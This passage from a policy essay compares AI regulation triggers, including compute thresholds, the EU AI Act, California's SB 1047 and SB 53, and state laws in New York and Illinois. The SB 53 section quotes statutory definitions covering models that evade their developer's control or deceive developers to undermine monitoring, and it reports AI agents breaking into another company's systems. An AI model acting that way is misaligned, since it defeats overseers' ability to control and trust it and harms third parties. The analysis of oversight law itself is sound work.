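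Owners of large computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so a few weeks is more realistic. From these reports, the government learned where a covered model could be trained, regardless of who was renting the machines.

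The order did not oblige anyone to test a model or to fix what a test found. It relied on companies being embarrassed to have nothing to report. A president could also revoke it, and President Trump did so on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates the training compute of published models, lists only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as above 10²⁶ operations. Both came out after the order was rescinded, so if the estimates are right, no company released a model above the general threshold while it was in force. The duty to report plans may still have applied to companies that were already training one.

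### The dispute over general-purpose models in the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 draft barely covered general-purpose models. According to the law firm White & Case, rules for the models themselves first appeared in the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023. Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, and by early November the talks seemed to be going reasonably well.

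The talks broke down on November 9. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, says that Germany, France and Italy suddenly reversed their position under pressure from national AI companies, and that Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out of a meeting two hours early. France had the start-up Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that when he left the room, he would have put the chance of success at "0% or 10%".

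On November 18 the three governments circulated a joint paper. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, quotes the paper's central proposal, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Euractiv (2023) reported that these codes would have no sanction regime, so it is unclear how they would be mandatory. According to TechInformed, the paper argued that the danger comes from how people apply AI, not from the underlying technology. The 2021 draft followed the same reasoning, which overlooked the abilities that a model brings to every application.

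Negotiators settled the matter in early December. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) describes a text with two tiers, in which any model above 10²⁵ operations automatically counted as "systemic". The final Act turned this rule into a presumption. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The codes that the three governments wanted became a way of complying with these binding duties.

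The law professor Hacker (2023) complained on December 9 that the threshold was too high, because only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models exceeded it. France may have found the threshold easier to accept because it covered so few models. But the French company Mistral probably exceeded it before the Act was in force. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

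### Why lawmakers chose training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for this trigger. Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of processors, so developers plan the computation carefully and know its size before they begin. A regulator can therefore require protection against theft during training, before test results are available. The company that rents out the processors can confirm the total without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer could deliberately score slightly lower on a benchmark with no real downside, but with a given training method, using less compute produces a worse model.

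Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate the processor cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, at 2024 prices and excluding salaries and failed experiments. A university department or small start-up would rarely spend that much, so the threshold excluded most small developers without requiring a definition of "small".

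The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

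Meta's Llama 3.1, published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Epoch AI lists the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold and 38% of the American one. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens. A smaller Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters required about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

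The formula is simple, but neither law fully specified what to count. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, warns that this vagueness leaves loopholes for developers who want to stay under a threshold. Heim and Koessler reply in effect that the details hardly matter while the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. A tenfold increase, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds, takes about 20 months at that pace.

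### What weakened the trigger

*More efficient algorithms* came first. A developer that finds a better training method or cleans up its data can get the same ability from fewer operations. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which DeepSeek-V3 beat on many standard tests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supported compute rules, had predicted that progress in hardware and software would erode many of the mechanisms it described.

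In *distillation*, a developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its answers. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the student can be nearly as capable as the teacher and still take fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. Recital 111 of the AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, which would include the teacher's answers, but it does not mention the much larger computation that produced the teacher. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model through a short round of further training, takes even less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts it at typically less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model.

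Reinforcement learning after pretraining made the estimate less useful. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the computing power used in pretraining, because later training usually added about 1%. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. In July 2025 xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". If the two stages use equal computing power, counting only pretraining misses half of the total.

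Recital 111 includes later training, so the EU's rule handles this problem better. But a count of operations doesn't measure how much they improved the model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with half the EU's threshold would perform like one at the American threshold. OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Epoch AI, although they were much better at mathematics than GPT-4.

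The most awkward change for the law was the growing use of computation during *inference*, when a model answers a question. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem a thousand times and keep the best attempt. Answering takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that makes 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each uses about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single problem. Half a million such problems would take 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU's threshold for a whole training run, but none of them would count as training.

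Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once may require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. These figures illustrate the scale, and the real ratio surely varies by task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference computation, because the gains level off until researchers find better ways to use it. The same paper reproduces a chart in which performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase.

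A legislator could add inference to the total, but the threshold would then depend on how people use the model as well as on how its developer made it. The same weights might be exempt in a phone app but covered when a laboratory runs them on a large cluster. The developer could not know before release which rules applied, though knowing this in advance was one of the main reasons for using compute as a threshold.

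### How many models now cross each line

These changes let some capable models fall below the thresholds, while growing budgets and cheaper processors push many more above them. The table combines Hacker's count from December 2023, Heim and Koessler's from July 2024, Epoch AI's list (with entries to about mid-2025), and a forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

| Date | Above 10²⁵ (AI Act) | Above 10²⁶ (Executive Order 14110) |
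|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-4 and perhaps two or three others | None known |
| July 2024 | One reported by its developer, several more by estimate | None reported |
| About mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| End of 2028 (median forecast) | 165 | 81 |

Steady exponential growth between the last two rows would put about 65 models above the EU's line in December 2026 and about nine above the American one. The American figure is little better than a guess because it starts from only two models. The EU figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI could not rule out that 22 more models were above the line. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so Epoch had to infer many of its estimates from test scores. When it checked this method against known cases, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

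Hacker thought the threshold too high in 2023, but others soon thought it too low. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed the Commission to raise it. They wanted to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

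Raising the threshold would reduce the paperwork, but efficient models below the current threshold would remain exempt, and some that the law now covers would become exempt too. A single threshold can't both reduce the paperwork and cover the efficient models that the law now misses.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of the facts cited against using training compute as a legal trigger. Compute loosely predicts how well a model predicts text, which loosely predicts what it can do, which loosely predicts its risk, and they call compute "a very crude proxy". They argue that it should only decide which models get a closer look. Testing should then decide what developers have to do, and they should be able to shed the extra duties if a model proves harmless. EU law already uses a threshold this way for online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly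 users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that a compute threshold need not catch every capable model if new dangers appear first in the largest ones. This is a good argument for using thresholds as an early warning, but a weaker one for using them as a lasting control, because a smaller and cheaper model may acquire the same ability a year or two later, when regulators have moved on to larger ones.

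Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, thinks compute is not reliable enough even to serve as a filter. No government explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models also keep overtaking large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts each year to catch the same top percentage of new models, and would combine compute with several measures of performance.

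A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady, but the law would cover only the top few percent of models even if every model that year could help to make a pathogen. To know its own duties, a developer would also have to guess what its rivals were about to release. Hooker's index of several measures seems the better part of the proposal.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from a newsletter on AI policy, argues that thresholds reward developers for using less compute, which speeds up the trend that makes them ineffective. The effect is probably small at the frontier, where compute is so expensive that companies already have enough reason to save it, but it could matter to a firm just below a threshold. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the same newsletter, is more favorable to Biden's order, calling it "a plausible first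 draft" if the aim was only to get a few large companies to talk to the government.

That seems about right for 2023, when a compute threshold picked out the companies that mattered and placed almost no burden on anyone else. But Heim and Koessler were wrong about the timing. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and doubted that later improvements would let a model skip generations of scaling. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, only months after their paper first appeared. A threshold is still useful after that, provided the law has another way to cover models that fall below it. The AI Act does this by letting the Commission designate models, whereas the American order only let the Commerce Department rewrite the criteria.

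### Triggers based on capability, company or spending

A capability trigger applies when a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how it was built. An American executive order of June 2026 takes this approach. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three federal agencies must develop classified tests of cyber skills and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", although developers take part voluntarily. Such a trigger would cover a distilled model, and it would also cover a model that reasons for hours if testers gave it that much time.

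A capability trigger applies only after someone has tested an existing model, so it comes too late to require security during training. Testers can also miss an ability that better prompting or more computation would reveal, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to look hard. If the tests are classified, companies may not know what would bring them under the rule. A compute trigger has none of these problems, so the two triggers work better together than either does alone.

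A company trigger applies to the developer instead of the model, using criteria such as revenue or number of users. Once a firm qualifies, its duties cover everything it develops, including small models and those it uses only internally. The firm can't avoid these duties by splitting one training run into several or by moving computation from training to answering queries. However, revenue can be a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with wealthy backers could build a frontier model before it sold anything, and a large retailer would qualify without building any model. California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem by combining revenue with compute.

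Total spending on AI research and computing is probably the best single sign of who is working at the frontier. It would cover experiments, reinforcement learning and internal use, which a count of pretraining compute misses, and accountants already know how to audit spending. A legislature would still have to stop companies from moving costs to a subsidiary or cloud partner, and raise the threshold as prices changed. A spending trigger would also miss a small firm that fine-tunes a published model for dangerous work in biology. The 2023 order's separate threshold for biological models, a thousand times lower than the general one, was meant to catch that kind of specialized work.

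Regulators could also supervise models directly as they answer queries, through the cloud companies that run them. Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict computation at that stage and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. None is adequate against a state-level operator determined to evade it, and cloud controls stop working once people run published weights on their own machines.

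## 2024 to 2026: American state laws on frontier AI

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's order remained in use after the order was revoked. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had already put it in SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophes that their models helped to cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that mostly requires developers to publish what they do about such risks. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

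### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It would also have applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute figures every year, with the dollar amounts changing only with inflation.

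Most of the duties depended on the term "critical harm", which had four parts:

- A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties.
- Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for.
- Harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where a person who did the same thing would be guilty of a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
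- Other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information a model provided if an ordinary person could reasonably have found that information elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

A developer's duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model from theft, even by highly skilled attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy under its control. This requirement did not cover copies running on other people's machines from published weights. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish it with any necessary redactions. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer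 had complied.

Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited release. It also prohibited internal use, except to train or evaluate that same model. A company therefore could not have used a new model to help develop its successor before finishing the assessment.

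From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed a statement about it. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who used enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

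Only the attorney general could seek penalties or damages under the bill, although an employee whom a company had silenced or punished for reporting a problem could ask a court for a temporary order. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million minimum, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The state could also seek damages, punitive damages and a court order, and the order might have come before anyone was hurt.

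Even after a disaster, the state would have had to prove a violation to hold a developer liable. For the most important duties, that meant proving a failure to take reasonable care. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

### The campaign for and against the bill

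Supporters of SB 1047 could fairly say that it required little that the largest companies had not already offered. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities and protect unreleased weights. The bill would have made similar duties enforceable. Negligence law already required reasonable care in general terms, and the bill would have specified in advance what that meant for developers, rather than leaving a jury to decide after a catastrophe. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier companies, who warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction.

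Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Linklaters' *A delicate balance* quotes OpenAI's warning that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls an unusual move. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that legislators had already made concessions, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, before the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

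The opponents' best argument concerned published weights. A developer would have had to take reasonable care over "derivatives" of its model, including copies that other people had modified. Because a company cannot withdraw weights after publishing them, it would have had to anticipate before release what strangers might do with them. Meta had good reason to fear that a court would find almost any such release unreasonable. A supporter could answer that a model that becomes dangerous after cheap modification should stay unpublished, but this would have harmed researchers and small firms that rely on free models.

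Opponents could also point out that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a frontier model. A surgeon's lawyer can call other surgeons to describe normal practice, but in 2024 only a handful of AI companies had any practice to describe, and no developer had reported a model above the bill's compute threshold. The bill listed factors for courts to consider, which helped a little, but a company could still have lost a lawsuit even if it had been as careful as all its rivals.

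### Newsom's objection: model size or use

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that the bill covered too little in some respects and too much in others. He warned that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the most expensive ones, so a law covering only the latter could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions", regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

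The complaint about small models was sound. DeepSeek-V3 appeared three months later and beat GPT-4 on many tests, using about 3% of the computing power needed to meet the bill's threshold. The state agency could have lowered that threshold, but it could not have removed the $100 million condition, which would have exempted more models as processors became cheaper. But this was a reason to sign the bill and extend it, or to pass a broader one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe "for a second" that the governor really thought the bill was too narrow, and suspected a political calculation.

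The complaint about use is weaker. Regulating by use works well for hiring software or loan scoring, where the setting largely determines the harm, but the harms in SB 1047 aren't tied to a setting. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask the same general chatbot that other people use for recipes, and a model may escape its developer's control before any customer has seen it. The European Commission's 2021 draft, which also sorted AI by use, had the same weakness.

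Newsom also somewhat overstated the burden. The bill's duties applied to the model and its developer, and a business that built a customer-service bot on the model would normally have had none. A developer whose tests found no dangerous ability could have released the model, though it would still have paid for tests, paperwork and audits. Those costs are small compared with a training run costing more than $100 million.

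*What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, reports that Newsom has since defended the veto as "the right decision at the time". Perhaps it was, given how little anyone knew about reasonable care. But despite his earlier objection about size, the law he signed a year later has the same 10²⁶ threshold and makes no distinction between uses.

### The expert report and "trust but verify"

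After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They looked for lessons in the early internet, consumer products and energy policy, and argued that evidence-based policy need not wait for observed harm, since simulations can also be evidence. They focused on public transparency, third-party risk assessment, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting adverse events.

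The report's approach became known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains that because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose their supporting evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. This is meant to ease the evidence dilemma, because the law's first purpose is to produce information that later laws can use.

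Wiener took up the idea within weeks. A July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced amendments requiring the largest companies to make public disclosures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the resulting bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

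### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

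The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, through its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of one of its frontier models, "will materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to," over 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

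- It provides "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and its conduct is a cyberattack or, for a human, "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft".
- It is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Risks do not count if they come from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, or from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

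A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury".
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine that company's controls or monitoring, other than in a test meant to provoke this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

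These definitions set a high bar for reporting. If a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would normally not have to report it. Only the item on deception can apply before any harm occurs, and even then the deception must make a disaster as large as the one in the first definition more likely. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, and Pho reports that the state concluded the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

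A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, protections for unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and risks from internal use. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

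A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part, though they don't have to use any. "Deploy" means giving third parties access, so a model used only inside the company needs no report.

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. This is one of the few American rules that cover internal deployment, but the state receives only a summary, and the statute gives it no power to intervene.

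California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers such a danger is not covered. That engineer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting a breach of SB 53, but that law might not cover reports of a danger that broke no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments.

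A court can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can bring the case. For the smallest company in this group, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act sets no such civil penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. A new, well-funded laboratory with no sales could easily be one of them.

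### What California gave up

| Issue | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Developer may not release it or use it internally | Developer explains how it assesses and reduces the risk |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop every copy it controls | No duty |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Report in 72 hours if it raises the risk of critical harm | Normally no report |
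| Attorney general's remedies | Penalties, damages and court orders | Penalties |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents |
| Compute threshold | An agency updates it | An agency recommends, and the Legislature decides |
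| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No duty |

SB 53 improves on its predecessor in some ways. It has no $100 million condition, it requires a public report with each new model, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it is weaker in other ways, as the table shows, and the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it a "weaker sequel". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened it further.

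### Transparency versus liability

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in New York and Michigan, like SB 53, emphasized transparency more than liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the state laws, defends this emphasis as the right starting point while the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A requirement that companies describe their tests still applies when the tests change, and it lets states enforce safety policies that companies wrote voluntarily.

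Critics reply that publishing a precaution doesn't make it adequate. SB 53 may reward vagueness, since a company is less likely to violate a framework that promises little. SB 1047 would have created the opposite incentive, because a court would have compared each company's protocol with those of its rivals. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Under SB 1047 the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted protocol and audit report, whereas SB 53 only requires a developer to keep the redacted information on file for five years.

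Bailey is probably right that disclosure was the sensible place to start, and the critics are right that California left out most of the verification. Losing the audit was more serious than losing liability. An audit can find failures before anyone is hurt, and an auditor can check whether a company followed its published framework without having to decide what reasonable care means. The loss of liability matters less because a $10 million penalty would not have changed much for a company facing a trillion-dollar disaster, and because SB 53 leaves ordinary negligence law in place. The law may even help future plaintiffs, who can use a company's framework to show that it knew about a danger and knew what to do about it.

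### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, that version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three laws as nearly identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describe what Illinois added.

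| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Closely follows California | Closely follows California |
| Duties | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports; no whistleblower section | As in California, plus an independent audit and stronger internal channels for whistleblowers |
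| Main deadlines | Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents in 72 hours | Audit every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |

Illinois's audit requirement is the most important difference. According to MultiState, advocates had pushed for the same clause in California and New York, but neither state's law kept it. The auditor examines whether a developer has complied with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). That should expose a company that ignores its own framework, but it may do little about one whose framework is too weak.

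Audits also require competent auditors who are independent of the companies they check. California has started to prepare for this with two further laws in 2026. One creates a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and the other sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. According to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom ordered agencies to fast-track both. The announcement also recommends mandatory outside oversight and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, which would partly return to the approach of SB 1047.

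Three similar laws may in practice become a national rule. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and developers can hardly run a separate safety program for each state. OpenAI, which fought SB 1047, has endorsed the common model and calls it "reverse federalism". The company has clear reasons to support the model, which spares it fifty different statutes and requires much less than SB 1047 did. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that federal preemption could still remove some of these laws.

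### The first year of SB 53

The main developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect, as the Legislature acknowledged in the act. The new law made breaking them a violation of state law. It also made undisclosed changes riskier, because a company must now publish its reasons for any material revision. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of developers' frameworks, examines such undisclosed changes.

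Proving a violation is difficult. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, interpreting the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. The dispute depended on the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had noted shortly before the law took effect that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

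Outsiders can't easily judge how well the state has enforced the law, because incident reports, internal-risk summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymized accounts of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. These may not contain much. According to the CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold.

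Singer and colleagues identify several choices that California still has to make. The state must decide how much detail to require in a framework. A regulator that accepts general statements will have nothing to enforce, but demanding precise instructions may push companies into following procedures that no longer suit their newest models. California also has to decide how to triage information about incidents. The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, and a report about a deceptive model requires quite different expertise. Few people have that expertise, as the study's own contributors illustrate. One of its writers has since joined that office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.

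By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations on which companies the law should cover. It may propose a different compute threshold or revenue test, taking into account whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply and whether an outsider could verify that. Compute and revenue meet these criteria more easily than tests of what a model can do, so the department may find it hard to recommend a definition that includes small but dangerous models.

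## 2024 to 2026: the European Union's AI Act in practice

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, two months before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It contains much of what California lost with that veto, including duties to test frontier models and reduce their risks, and a regulator that can take a model off the market. But its rules take effect in stages, and the European Commission could not enforce the duties on frontier developers until August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) took effect and postponed most of the rules on high-risk AI.

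### What the Act requires

The adopted Act keeps the levels of risk from the Commission's 2021 draft, which sorted AI by its intended purpose. The top level consists of practices that the Act bans. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

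High-risk systems come next, in the same two groups as in the draft. The first is listed uses in sensitive areas, such as hiring, exams and credit. The second is AI safety components in products that already need independent checks, such as surgical robots. "Provider" is the Act's term for a company that develops a model or system and offers it under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and check the system against the rules before they sell it.

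The Act also has separate duties for general-purpose models. All providers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must also evaluate it (which includes trying to make it misbehave), reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

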